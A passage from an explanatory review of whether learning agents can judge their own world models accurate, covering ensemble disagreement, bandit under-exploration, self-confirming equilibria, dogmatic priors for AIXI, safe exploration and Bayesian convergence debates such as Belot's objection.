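At speed 3, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.7, and their average is off by 1.8. At speed 20, the standard deviation is 11 and the average is off by 287. The disagreement grows by a factor of about 16 far from the data, but the error grows by about 160. The models have different data but similar errors because none of them can represent a curve.

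*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, likewise notes that highly correlated models give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Researchers have to test experimentally whether the models respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

More training can make the problem worse. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with an example equivalent to this one. A factory makes two kinds of machine in equal numbers, each with a left and a right button. The left button lights a lamp half the time on both kinds. The right button lights it 90% of the time on one kind and 10% on the other. An agent that presses only the left button can never find out which kind it has.

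The best prediction for the right button is then 50%, and every well-trained network learns it. In Young's experiment, disagreement within groups of eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The correct value, which measures how much the next result depends on the kind of machine, was 0.368 throughout. More presses of the left button wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the kind of machine, but pressing the right button would.

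Young also shows that disagreement between models can depend on an arbitrary setting. Suppose each model adds up two inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the data show only that the weights sum to 3. Training corrects the sum but leaves the difference between the weights at its random starting value. The models' disagreement about that difference therefore depends only on how widely the programmer spread the starting weights. If the starting weights are a hundred times smaller, so is the spread of the predictions, and the agent may stop exploring although it has learned nothing more.

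### Estimating where a world model can be trusted

Some agents use disagreement to decide which of their model's predictions to rely on. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) work with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model from images and then practises on sequences of events that the model generates. They train a small ensemble alongside the world model and use its disagreement both to add to the agent's reward for exploring and to filter the practice sequences. The filter flags a state if disagreement is well above the recent average for that step, and discards a sequence with too many flagged states.

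In a driving simulator, their agent scored 476 after 100,000 training steps, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres instead of 391. Its crash intensity was also about 25% higher, roughly in line with the extra distance. These results support using the method to train a better driver, but they don't show that the model is accurate inside the estimated boundary. The boundary is set relative to an average, so if the model became equally unsure about everything, the average would rise too, and the filter might discard no more than before.

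Other tests have compared disagreement with actual error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between the two when the agent behaved much as it had in training, but only 0.03 when it acted at random. Combining disagreement with a score for how close the situation was to the training data improved the ranking.

To test what happens when the world changes, Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, then changed the physics partway through. The table shows how much each quantity differed from its value in an otherwise identical run with unchanged physics. "Observed error" is the gap, which the robot can measure, between the model's last prediction and the image that arrived.

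| Change | True error in the block's position | Disagreement | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| More friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the models' predictions became much less accurate but agreed more with each other. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. A change in the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

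The models did not use the block's motion to make predictions. When Khan and Šiljak removed all motion from the recent images, the models' error changed by at most a few per cent. The training data had contained only one level of friction, so the models could predict well without using motion, and they could not detect that the block now slid further. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more varied ensemble to help. They suggest models that infer the physics from recent motion, but haven't yet tested any.

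The ensemble was small and trained only briefly, although a fully trained version of the model also ignored motion. Disagreement within the ensemble was still useful for ordinary predictions one step ahead, where its rank correlation with true error was 0.56, but the correlation was only 0.22 at fifteen steps. Observed error is a better warning that the world has changed, but the robot can measure it only after acting.

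### Testing whether new observations still add knowledge

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, propose a test that looks at a run of observations together. Mutual information measures how much knowing the input to a system reduces uncertainty about its output. With few observations, the usual estimate is too low when there is little noise, so it should rise as an agent learns more. Mutual information surprise is the change in the estimate after m new observations, added to n old ones. When n is small compared with the number of possible inputs and outputs, and m is much smaller than n, the change should lie within

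ln((n + m)/n) ± √(2m ln(2/ρ)) · ln(n + m)/(n + m)

with probability at least 1 − ρ. A change below this range suggests that the agent is repeating itself or that the system has become noisier. A change above it suggests a discovery, less noise, or exploration that is moving too fast to check its results.

Suppose an agent has made 100 noise-free observations, all with different inputs and outputs, and then keeps repeating one of them. With ρ = 10%, the estimate falls by 0.14 after ten repeats, still within the range. After sixteen repeats it has fallen by 0.27, past the limit of 0.25, and the test reports a problem. Learning progress would be zero here, as it would be if the agent had mastered the whole system.

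Wang and colleagues tried the test in six simulated situations, including ordinary exploration, repetition and corrupted outputs, and it responded as intended in all of them. They then used it to supervise ten mobile sensors that mapped pollution on a grid where a new source appeared every 50 time steps. When the test detected a problem, the system either changed how widely it explored or split its data into old and new and kept whichever part continued to make sense. This reduced the average error by 24% to 76%, depending on the sampling method. Supervised systems that took 10 readings per step also beat unsupervised ones that took 25.

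A result within the expected range doesn't mean that the model is right. For the agent that waits after every third press of a lamp with k = 10, the lamp is always dark, so the estimated mutual information between action and result stays at exactly zero. After 1,000 steps, the version of the test for systems with few possible outputs gives an expected rise of about 0.00001 over the next ten steps, give or take 0.05, so the actual change of zero is within range. Because the test compares new observations with older ones, it can detect that an agent has begun to repeat itself, but not that it has been doing so from the start.

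## When acting on a wrong model hides the evidence against it

An agent may keep repeating a harmless experiment because every alternative looks worse under its model. Someone who has one bad meal at a restaurant and never goes back won't find out that the chef was away that day. In such cases, the model determines which observations the agent collects, and none of them contradicts it. This can happen even if realizability holds, the agent updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and an action that could expose the error is available at every step.

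### How an agent abandons the better arm

The simplest example is a bandit problem. At each step the agent pulls one of two arms and gets a reward of 1 or 0. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent knows this. Arm B does so with probability 0.6, but the agent doesn't know this and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The agent always pulls the arm with the higher expected immediate reward, and it chooses B if they are equal.

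After s payouts and f failures, the agent's estimate for B is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This falls below one half only when f exceeds s, so the agent pulls B until failures first outnumber payouts, then switches to A. Since it already knows how often A pays, no later observation changes its model, and it never returns to B.

Let h be the probability that failures ever get one ahead of payouts. The first pull fails with probability 0.4, which is enough. If it pays instead, failures have to gain one to draw level and then one more to get ahead, and each of these gains happens with probability h. So

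h = 0.4 + 0.6h².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Because B pays out more often than it fails, payouts have some chance of never falling behind failures, which rules out 1. So the agent abandons the better arm with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

| Pulls of B before the agent abandons it | Probability | Final estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 4.6% | 0.43 |
| 7 or more | 12.5% | Between 0.44 and 0.5 |
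| Never abandons it | 33.3% | Approaches 0.60 |

These lasting errors are all underestimates, because an underestimate stops the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. If B really paid with probability 0.4, an agent that overrated it would keep pulling it, and by the same calculation, failures would eventually outnumber successes with probability 1, correcting the overestimate.

An agent that has abandoned B will pass any quiet-period test, however long. It also has perfect on-policy accuracy, because it predicts arm A correctly. A rule that requires low uncertainty about both arms would do better. After a single failure, the agent still gives B a 25% chance of being the better arm, so its model would not count as finished. But the agent has no reason to reduce that uncertainty, so it would never satisfy the rule.

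### Why patience doesn't prevent it

This agent cares only about the next pull, whereas a patient agent would also value what it could learn from B and use later. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this idea to a seller who doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at different prices. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe Rothschild's question as whether a seller who follows an optimal policy is certain to learn everything about demand. Rothschild showed that, in general, the seller is not.

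For example, suppose the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, and B fails on its first four pulls. The agent's estimate for B is now 1/6, so pulling B again instead of A would lower the expected immediate reward by 0.33. Even if that pull revealed B's exact probability, the knowledge would add only about 0.0026 to the expected reward of each later step, because B is probably the worse arm. All later steps together count 99 times as much as the present one, so the knowledge is worth at most 0.26, less than the 0.33 lost. The agent should therefore stop pulling B, if it hasn't already.

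An arm that succeeds with probability 0.6 fails on its first four pulls 2.6% of the time, so even an optimal agent abandons it at least that often. If the agent discounts by only 0.1% per step, the same argument requires seven failures in a row, which happen 0.16% of the time. Greater patience makes the mistake rarer, but its probability stays above zero for any fixed discount rate. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (2012) cites a more general result that Banks and Sundaram proved in 1992. Under this kind of discounting, whenever an optimal strategy selects an arm, it has a positive probability of selecting that arm forever.

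Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved that under general conditions an agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. The optimal strategy leads to complete learning in only some of their cases. An agent that stops learning may therefore be acting optimally, because learning more would reduce its immediate reward by more than it expects to gain later. So an observer can't infer that an agent's model is accurate from the fact that it acts optimally.

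Harrison and colleagues give the example of a seller who keeps experimenting with customers but learns nothing. The seller knows that one of two demand models is true. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first model and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. Both give a probability of 0.5 when the price is 1, so the seller can't tell from sales at that price which model is true.

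Suppose the seller gives the second model a probability of 2/3 and sets whatever price maximizes expected revenue from the next customer. Averaging the two models gives a purchase probability of 1 − 0.5p, so the best price is exactly 1. The seller charges 1, half of the customers buy as expected, and the second model's probability stays at 2/3. Revenue is 0.50 per customer. The best price would earn 0.54 if the first model were true and 0.53 if the second were.

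This can happen even if the seller doesn't start at 2/3. Harrison and colleagues show that prices can converge to the uninformative price, which they call an "indeterminate equilibrium". They note that McLennan found the same kind of incomplete learning in 1984 for a patient seller who could choose from a continuous range of prices.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described such situations in games in general terms. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about how others would respond to a move that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, also requires correct beliefs about those responses.

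For example, a small airline is considering a route that a large airline already flies. Entering would earn it 2 if the large airline accepted a competitor and lose it 1 if the large airline started a price war. Staying out earns 0. The small airline thinks a price war is 80% likely, so it expects entry to earn 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and it stays out. In fact, the large airline would accept a competitor. The small airline would enter if it thought a price war was less than two-thirds likely, but as long as it stays out, it sees nothing that would change its mind.

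In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's model is accurate on-policy and the agent has a reason not to change its policy. In a companion paper, Fudenberg and Levine studied players who learn from repeated games and found that if the players live long and are very patient, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. This agrees with the bandit calculation, in which a more patient agent was less likely to stop too soon.

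### Closed-loop identification

Control engineers face the same problem when a controller must learn about a system while running it. In 1979 Vivek Borkar and Pravin Varaiya analysed a controller with a finite list of candidate models, one of which is true. The designer specifies a control law for each model in advance. At every step, the controller picks the model that makes its observations most probable and applies that model's control law.

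Borkar and Varaiya proved that the controller's estimate converges. Write θ* for the model it settles on, θ° for the true model and π for the control law that belongs to θ*. They showed that in every state s, for every next state s′,

P(s′ | s, π(s), θ*) = P(s′ | s, π(s), θ°).

The two models therefore make the same predictions under the controller's current control law, but their predictions may differ under every other control law, including the best one.

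Suppose a pump has two settings, and the controller considers two models of how often it fails.

| | Failures at setting 1 | Failures at setting 2 | Setting the controller uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False model | 10% of steps | 20% of steps | 1 |
| True model | 10% of steps | 5% of steps | 2 |

The controller starts with the true model and so uses setting 2. Each failure quadruples the likelihood ratio of the false model to the true one, and each step without a failure lowers it by about 16%. One failure in the first nine steps is enough to put the false model ahead, and this happens 37% of the time. The controller then switches to setting 1, where both models predict the same failure rate, so the false model stays ahead permanently. The pump now fails at the rate the false model predicts, which is twice the rate under setting 2.

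This controller started with the correct model and lost it through bad luck. It could not recover because its new control law produced no evidence about which model was correct.

### The dogmatic prior

A larger model class doesn't solve the problem. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized, uncomputable Bayesian agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. Its prior gives every computable environment positive probability, so realizability holds in any computable world. But whether AIXI explores still depends on how the prior distributes probability among those environments.

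Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a prior under which AIXI may never explore. They start with any computable policy and any ordinary prior of AIXI's kind. They then add an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from the policy, an outcome they call "hell". For a small number ε, the new "dogmatic" prior gives the added environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/(1 + ε).

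If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its rewards, the agent reasons as follows:

1. While it follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict every observation equally well. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their shares unchanged.
2. Both parts give the policy the same expected value. Suppose this is above ε.
3. Any other action is worth nothing under the added environment and at most 1 under the ordinary prior. Its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

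The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than ε from it. With ε = 0.01, it is 99% sure that any departure leads to hell. It would keep pulling an arm it expected to pay 5% of the time, even if the arm beside it paid every time. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI correctly predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence, whereas random guesses would get half right.

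This case is worse for internal criteria than the bandit example, where the agent remained visibly uncertain about arm B. An agent with the dogmatic prior is 99% sure before its first observation, so it would immediately pass a test requiring 95% confidence.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but explain that it is hard to exclude on principle. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. Requiring a language that can run programs from some standard language with only a short prefix would not exclude the dogmatic prior, because with ε = 0.01, a language that produces it needs a prefix of only seven bits. One could also demand a short translation in the other direction, but someone would still have to choose the standard language.

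Less extreme priors can also make an agent explore too little. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that an agent that maximizes expected reward doesn't explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, whichever positive prior it uses. Asymptotic optimality means that the agent's performance eventually approaches the best possible in every environment in the class.

Some narrower problems are exceptions. An agent that predicts a sequence and cares only about its next prediction succeeds under any of these priors, because a threat of future punishment can't influence it. A Bayesian agent also approaches optimal performance in Markov decision processes where it can recover from every mistake, if it looks further and further ahead over time.

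### Forced exploration, optimism and Thompson sampling

The most direct remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries an action that its model rates as worse. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 pulls are enough to estimate arm B's probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. An agent that pulls B on 1% of steps needs about 73,800 steps to make that many pulls. If it keeps exploring at that rate after finding the better arm, it will continue to lose 0.1 in expected reward on 1% of steps.

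The agent can avoid this permanent loss by lowering its exploration rate slowly enough. If it explores at step t with probability 1/√t, it reaches 738 exploratory pulls after about 136,000 steps, and the share of exploratory steps still falls towards zero. With probability 1/t, it would make only about 14 exploratory pulls in its first million steps.

Optimism works because an agent tries the actions it overestimates, and the results correct its estimates. The agent compares 0.5 with a value near the top of the range it considers plausible for B, rather than with B's average estimate. After one failure, it is 95% sure that B's probability of success is below 0.78. Since 0.78 is above 0.5, it tries B again. R-max is an extreme case because it assumes the maximum reward for every action it has tried too few times.

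The agent also has to raise its confidence level towards 100% as time passes. If the level stays at 95%, the limit after four straight failures is 0.45, and the agent abandons B. Once the level exceeds 96.9%, the limit rises above 0.5 and the agent tries B again.

Thompson sampling is a third remedy. At each step the agent draws one model at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts as if that model were true. After B fails once, the agent draws a value above 0.5 for B a quarter of the time, and after four straight failures, one time in 32. This chance stays the same while the agent pulls only A, so it eventually tries B again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as a way to ease AIXI's problem with bad priors.

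In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) developed a closely related method, the Bayesian control rule. A designer supplies one expert policy for each possible environment. The agent chooses an expert at random according to its current beliefs about the environment, and takes the action the expert recommends. Ortega and Braun prove that, under assumptions they describe as mild, the agent's behaviour converges to that of the expert for the true environment.

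Ortega and Braun's method also prevents an agent from confirming its own beliefs by treating its actions as evidence. Suppose one expert always pulls A, the other always pulls B, and the agent gives each a probability of one half. It randomly picks the first expert and pulls A. If it treated that action as evidence, it would become certain that the first expert was right, because only that expert would have pulled A. But the action came from the agent's own random choice, so it provides no information about the environment. Ortega and Braun's agent updates its beliefs only on how the environment responds.

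Exploration alone may not help if the data are biased in another way. *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2021) describes a "self-fulfilling bias" in algorithms that learn from endogenous data, meaning data in which unmeasured factors influence both what the algorithm sees and the outcome. The bias changes the algorithm's decisions, which change the data it collects. The paper's algorithm corrects this bias and recovers the true parameter values by using instrumental variables, quantities that influence the decision but affect the outcome only through it.

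These remedies can cause little loss when mistakes are small. In the pricing example, the seller only has to avoid prices close to 1. Harrison and colleagues prove that under two modified versions of the short-sighted policy, the seller's total loss compared with a seller who knows the true demand stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

### When exploration can be fatal

An agent can't use these remedies safely if some of its mistakes are irreversible. Suppose each exploratory action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving 738 such actions is 48%, and that chance approaches zero as it keeps exploring.

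Leike and Hutter's remedy is BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013 by adding phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever prior it uses. But Leike and Hutter object that to achieve this, it has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

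The standard is also flawed because it compares the agent's performance only with the best it can still achieve from its current position. An agent that falls into an inescapable pit where every action earns nothing counts as optimal from then on. Its model of the pit may also be accurate, like the model of the agent that has permanently unplugged the lamp machine.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter later proved a stronger result. Under an assumption about its actual environment, an agent that is guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will be either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. To cover every possibility, the agent must eventually try everything, including whatever would destroy it. They propose an agent that learns from a mentor, and guarantee only that it will eventually perform about as well as the mentor. In related work, Cohen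 and Hutter describe a pessimistic agent that plans for the worst among its plausible models and can ask a mentor to act for it.

A mentor's experience can replace some of the agent's own experiments, but that information comes from outside the agent. Without it, the agent has no reliable way to tell justified caution from dogma. For example, an agent that never leaves a path because it believes the ground beside the path is mined will have the same history whether or not there are mines. Stepping off the path to find out is the right choice if there are no mines, but it destroys the agent if there are.

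### Why reliable success requires an accurate model

An agent can perform well at one task with a badly wrong model, but this becomes harder as the range of tasks grows. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent which reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned the environment's transition probabilities. These probabilities can be reconstructed from the agent's actions alone.

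The theorem describes an agent by two numbers. The goal depth n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. The failure rate δ says how far it may fall short of the best possible agent: for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable. For any transition with true probability P, the reconstructed probability P̂ then satisfies

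|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a robot's push opens a door 30% of the time, and the robot achieves every goal of depth up to 101 at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. Then n = 101 and δ = 0.1, and the error is at most 0.068. For a second robot that does equally well on goals of depth up to 1,001, the error is at most 0.022. Even if the second robot succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, its error would be at most 0.065.

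The proof reconstructs the probability from a series of choices by the agent. For each k, the agent's first action commits it to aiming for either at most k door openings in 50 pushes or more than k. (The first action and two sub-goals for each push make a depth of 101.) For small k, a perfect agent chooses "more than k". It switches to "at most k" when k reaches 15, the median number of openings. Dividing 15 by 50 gives 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the bound depends on δ.

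The theorem assumes that:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is irreversible.
- The agent sees the full state.
- The agent's choices aren't random.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 1%, the first robot's error can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so its reconstructed model may leave the transition out. An agent that is optimal only for single-step goals need not have learned the probabilities at all, because it can choose the action most likely to succeed without knowing how likely that is.

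In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The reconstructed models were still accurate on average, and their error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. If δ is below one half, the result still holds, with a somewhat larger error bound, when the agent chooses at random or can't see the full state. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first action, such an agent can move at random and still achieve the goals in the proof as often as any other agent could, but it needs to know the probabilities to choose the right goal at the start.

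Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because its goals refer to states it can't see. If the goals referred only to its observations, the agent could be optimal without knowing how the underlying world works. Someone therefore has to check success against the actual state of the environment.

An agent that sees everything could count its own successes, but it would still not know its failure rate, δ. That rate compares the agent with the best possible policy in the true environment, and the agent would need to know that environment to work out how well the best policy does.

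The bandit agent that abandoned arm B after one failure shows the difference. Suppose it must bet on whether B will pay more than five times in ten pulls. It assigns a 77% probability to "five or fewer", so it bets on that. That bet actually wins 37% of the time, while the other wins 63%. The agent therefore succeeds only 58% as often as it could, which makes its failure rate on this task 42% relative to the better bet.

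*General agents contain world models* also considers an agent whose success is measured by its own model instead of the true environment. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, whether or not that model is accurate. The bandit agent made the best possible bet according to its own beliefs, and its failure rate by that measure is zero.

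## When a Bayesian agent is certain that its beliefs will converge to the truth

An agent can also use its own beliefs to predict whether its model will become accurate. Under standard conditions, a Bayesian agent must be certain that its posterior (its updated probabilities for the models) will converge to the truth. This certainty follows from the rules of probability, whatever the environment is like, so the agent is just as certain when its posterior will not converge to the truth.

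### When one model has nearly all the probability

A Bayesian agent can stop when its posterior is concentrated, meaning that nearly all the probability is on one model. Suppose the agent again has a coin that is either fair or a fake that always lands tails, and at first considers the two equally likely. Each toss that lands tails doubles the odds that the coin is fake. After seven tails the odds are 128 to 1, so the agent is more than 99% sure and stops.

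This rule needs no correction for repeated checking, unlike a test that waits for 300 quiet trials in a row. The agent calls a coin fake only when it gives that answer a probability of at least 99%, so by its own prior it expects at most 1% of these answers to be wrong. The actual share of errors depends on how many of the coins are fake. If half are, fewer than 1% of the coins the agent calls fake are fair, but if only one in 10,000 is, the share rises to almost 99%.

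### Doob's theorem

In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true model with probability 1. The theorem requires that the class contain the true model (realizability) and that unlimited data would distinguish the models (identifiability). Paul Lévy proved a related theorem in 1937 about yes-or-no questions on an endless stream of data. With probability 1, the agent's probability for "yes" approaches 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

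In both theorems, "with probability 1" refers to probability under the agent's own prior. The combinations of environment and data for which the agent fails to converge have a total probability of zero under that prior, but the real environment need not be drawn from it. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, points out that nothing outside the agent guarantees its success. She thinks the theorem matters because it shows that an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability can't doubt that it will learn from experience.

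Two agents press the lamp machine's button at every step. One gives each count k a prior probability of 1/2^k, and the other considers only counts from 1 to 8. Before the first press, both are certain that they will identify the lamp. The first agent's prior gives every working lamp a positive probability, so the theorem guarantees that it will identify any of them. The second agent's prior gives k = 10 a probability of zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will identify that lamp, and the agent fails to do so.

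If a model has a continuous parameter, such as a coin's bias, each exact value usually has a prior probability of zero, so Doob's theorem guarantees nothing about any particular value. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) surveys results by the statistician David Freedman that help fill this gap. If each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior concentrates on the true value as long as the prior gives positive probability to every range around it, however narrow.

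With infinitely many possible outcomes, this condition is no longer enough. Freedman showed that, for any two hypotheses, some prior meets the condition for the first but leads the agent's beliefs to concentrate on the second when the first is true. An agent with that prior would stop with the wrong model even though it had never ruled out the right one.

Nielsen (2020), in *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity*, cites a complaint by Clark Glymour, John Earman and others that convergence theorems of this kind describe how Bayesian agents believe their probabilities will behave, not how those probabilities will actually behave.

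### Belot's objection

Belot goes further and argues that a theory of rationality shouldn't require this belief. His argument concerns an agent that sees an endless stream of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the stream is periodic, meaning that it repeats one pattern forever. The agent succeeds if its probability for "periodic" eventually stays above one half when the stream is periodic, or below one half when it isn't.

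1. No finite amount of data can settle the question, because any finite beginning can continue periodically or not.
2. A reasonable agent therefore keeps an open mind. Whatever it has seen, some further data would raise its probability for "periodic" to at least one half, and other data would lower it below one half.
3. Every open-minded agent fails on a typical stream, because its probability keeps crossing one half.
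4. By Lévy's theorem, the agent must nevertheless give its own failure a probability of zero.
5. It is unreasonable to require certainty of success at a task where failure is typical.

*For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson, 2016) describes a prior that shows how such a failure happens. The prior assigns half its probability to a fair coin and half to periodic streams, with short patterns more likely than long ones. After two or more symbols, an agent with this prior thinks the stream is more likely than not to be periodic exactly when the data begin with two full copies of some pattern and have followed it since. For example, after 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, the agent's probability that the stream is periodic is about 80%.

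Someone who wants this agent to fail can repeat everything so far, break the pattern, repeat everything again, and so on:

| Data so far | Agent's probability for "periodic" |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 60% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 20% |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 51% |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.5% |
| The same seven symbols twice | Just over 50% |

The full stream isn't periodic, but the agent never settles on that answer.

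Such streams are typical in a sense defined by a game. Two players take turns adding as many symbols as they like to a stream. The first player wants the agent to settle on the resulting stream, and the second wants it not to. The second player can always win by repeating the whole sequence so far and then breaking the pattern. Mathematicians call a set of streams meagre if the second player can always keep the resulting stream out of it, and they call a property typical if the streams without it form a meagre set.

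Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many streams, and that every finite sequence is the beginning of some such stream. A small change to the prior can repair some failures, but it creates others. Non-Bayesian methods fail in the same way, but only the Bayesian has to be certain of avoiding failure. Belot objects that this requirement makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

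### Which premise to reject

A Bayesian could reject the second premise and forbid open-minded priors. Belot replies with the example of a physical system that is probably chaotic but may be periodic with a very complicated pattern. It seems wrong to insist that some finite set of observations must settle whether the system is periodic, whatever is observed later.

Belot describes a related problem for every prior, open-minded or not. Each day, a forecaster announces the probability of snow the next day. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain that, in the long run, its forecasts will match the frequency of snow, both on days when it thinks snow is likely and on days when it doesn't. But each forecaster is wrong about this on a typical sequence of days.

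Simon Huttegger questions whether the topological sense of "typical" matters to rational belief. As Zaffora Blando quotes him, topology is a theory of closeness and probability is a theory of rational degrees of belief, so there is no reason to expect general principles that connect them in the way Belot needs. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Huttegger argues that the worry mostly disappears if convergence means learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations.

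Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that Belot's topological conditions are self-defeating because they require extreme prior beliefs, for example about long-run frequencies. In the game, the second player can add enough zeros to bring the share of ones below 10%, then enough ones to raise it above 90%, and repeat this every turn. The share of ones therefore never settles on a typical stream. An agent that expected its own stream to be typical in this sense would be sure that long-run frequencies don't exist, which is itself an immodest belief.

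This is the most damaging reply to the third premise. Zaffora Blando notes that Freedman used topological typicality before Belot, in the 1960s, to study when Bayesian estimates converge.

Weatherson accepts the objection against agents with a single prior but rejects the assumption that a rational agent has only one. His agent has a set of priors and is confident of a claim only if every prior in the set gives it a high probability. Each prior in the set gives half its probability to the prior in the table's example and half to streams that would make an agent with that prior keep changing its mind forever. Those streams aren't periodic, but however much of one the agent has seen, some prior in the set will later give "periodic" a probability of at least one half, so the agent never settles on the right answer. Every prior in the set therefore gives the agent a probability of at least one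 half of failing, although an agent with any one of those priors alone would be certain of succeeding. Weatherson compares the set to a parliament, which can have legitimate powers that no single member could claim.

Weatherson admits that no rational person would hold these beliefs, and offers them only as proof that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible. The modesty also disappears once the data contain a pattern that has occurred twice and begun again, because the set of priors then shrinks to one, which assigns probability 1 to success. He sketches a way to avoid this.

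Adam Elga rejects countable additivity, which the proof of the theorem uses. Under this rule, the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. Suppose an agent without this rule thinks that a stream is either random forever or random up to some point and zero from then on. It gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, but gives every particular stopping point a probability of zero. Any finite beginning is then equally likely on both hypotheses, so the agent's probability stays at one half whatever it sees. The agent can work this out in advance and expect not to learn which hypothesis is true.

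Belot later called the results of Weatherson and Elga encouraging but insufficient. A statistician can choose a new prior for each question, but a theory of rationality has to describe one set of beliefs that serves for every question the agent might face.

*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, 2022) keeps the standard rules but adds infinitely large numbers, so that a stream can have a "last" symbol beyond every finite stage. An agent can then believe that it will never learn what that symbol is, while still expecting to learn a long-run frequency. The original theorem remains true, but the added detail lets the agent distinguish questions that finite data can approximately answer from those they can't.

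On many practical questions, a Bayesian agent can converge to the truth on every data stream. Zaffora Blando considers an agent that estimates a quantity, such as a temperature, from its successive binary digits. If the agent's prior gives positive probability to every finite string of initial digits, its estimates converge to the true value on every stream. Belot's objection applies only to harder questions, although Zaffora Blando shows that every sufficiently complex class of problems contains some.

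Both sides of the dispute agree that every Bayesian agent with a single, countably additive prior is certain of converging to the truth, so this certainty provides no information about the environment. For an agent that has to decide when to stop, this point matters more than the dispute. Like identification in the limit, the theorems also don't tell the agent when to stop.

### When the class does not contain the truth

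In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens to the posterior when realizability fails. For independent observations, and under some technical conditions, it concentrates on the model in the class that is closest to the truth in relative entropy. If P is the true distribution of an observation x and Q is the model's, the relative entropy is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

This is the average extra surprisal, in bits per observation, from using Q instead of P. If model A's average surprisal is d bits per observation lower than model B's, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of about 2^(dn) over n observations. With enough observations, even a tiny difference leads the agent to strongly favor A over B, however bad both models are.

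For example, an environment produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, and the agent's class contains only coins, each with a fixed probability q of producing a 1. After 2m symbols, the likelihood of q is

q^m (1 − q)^m,

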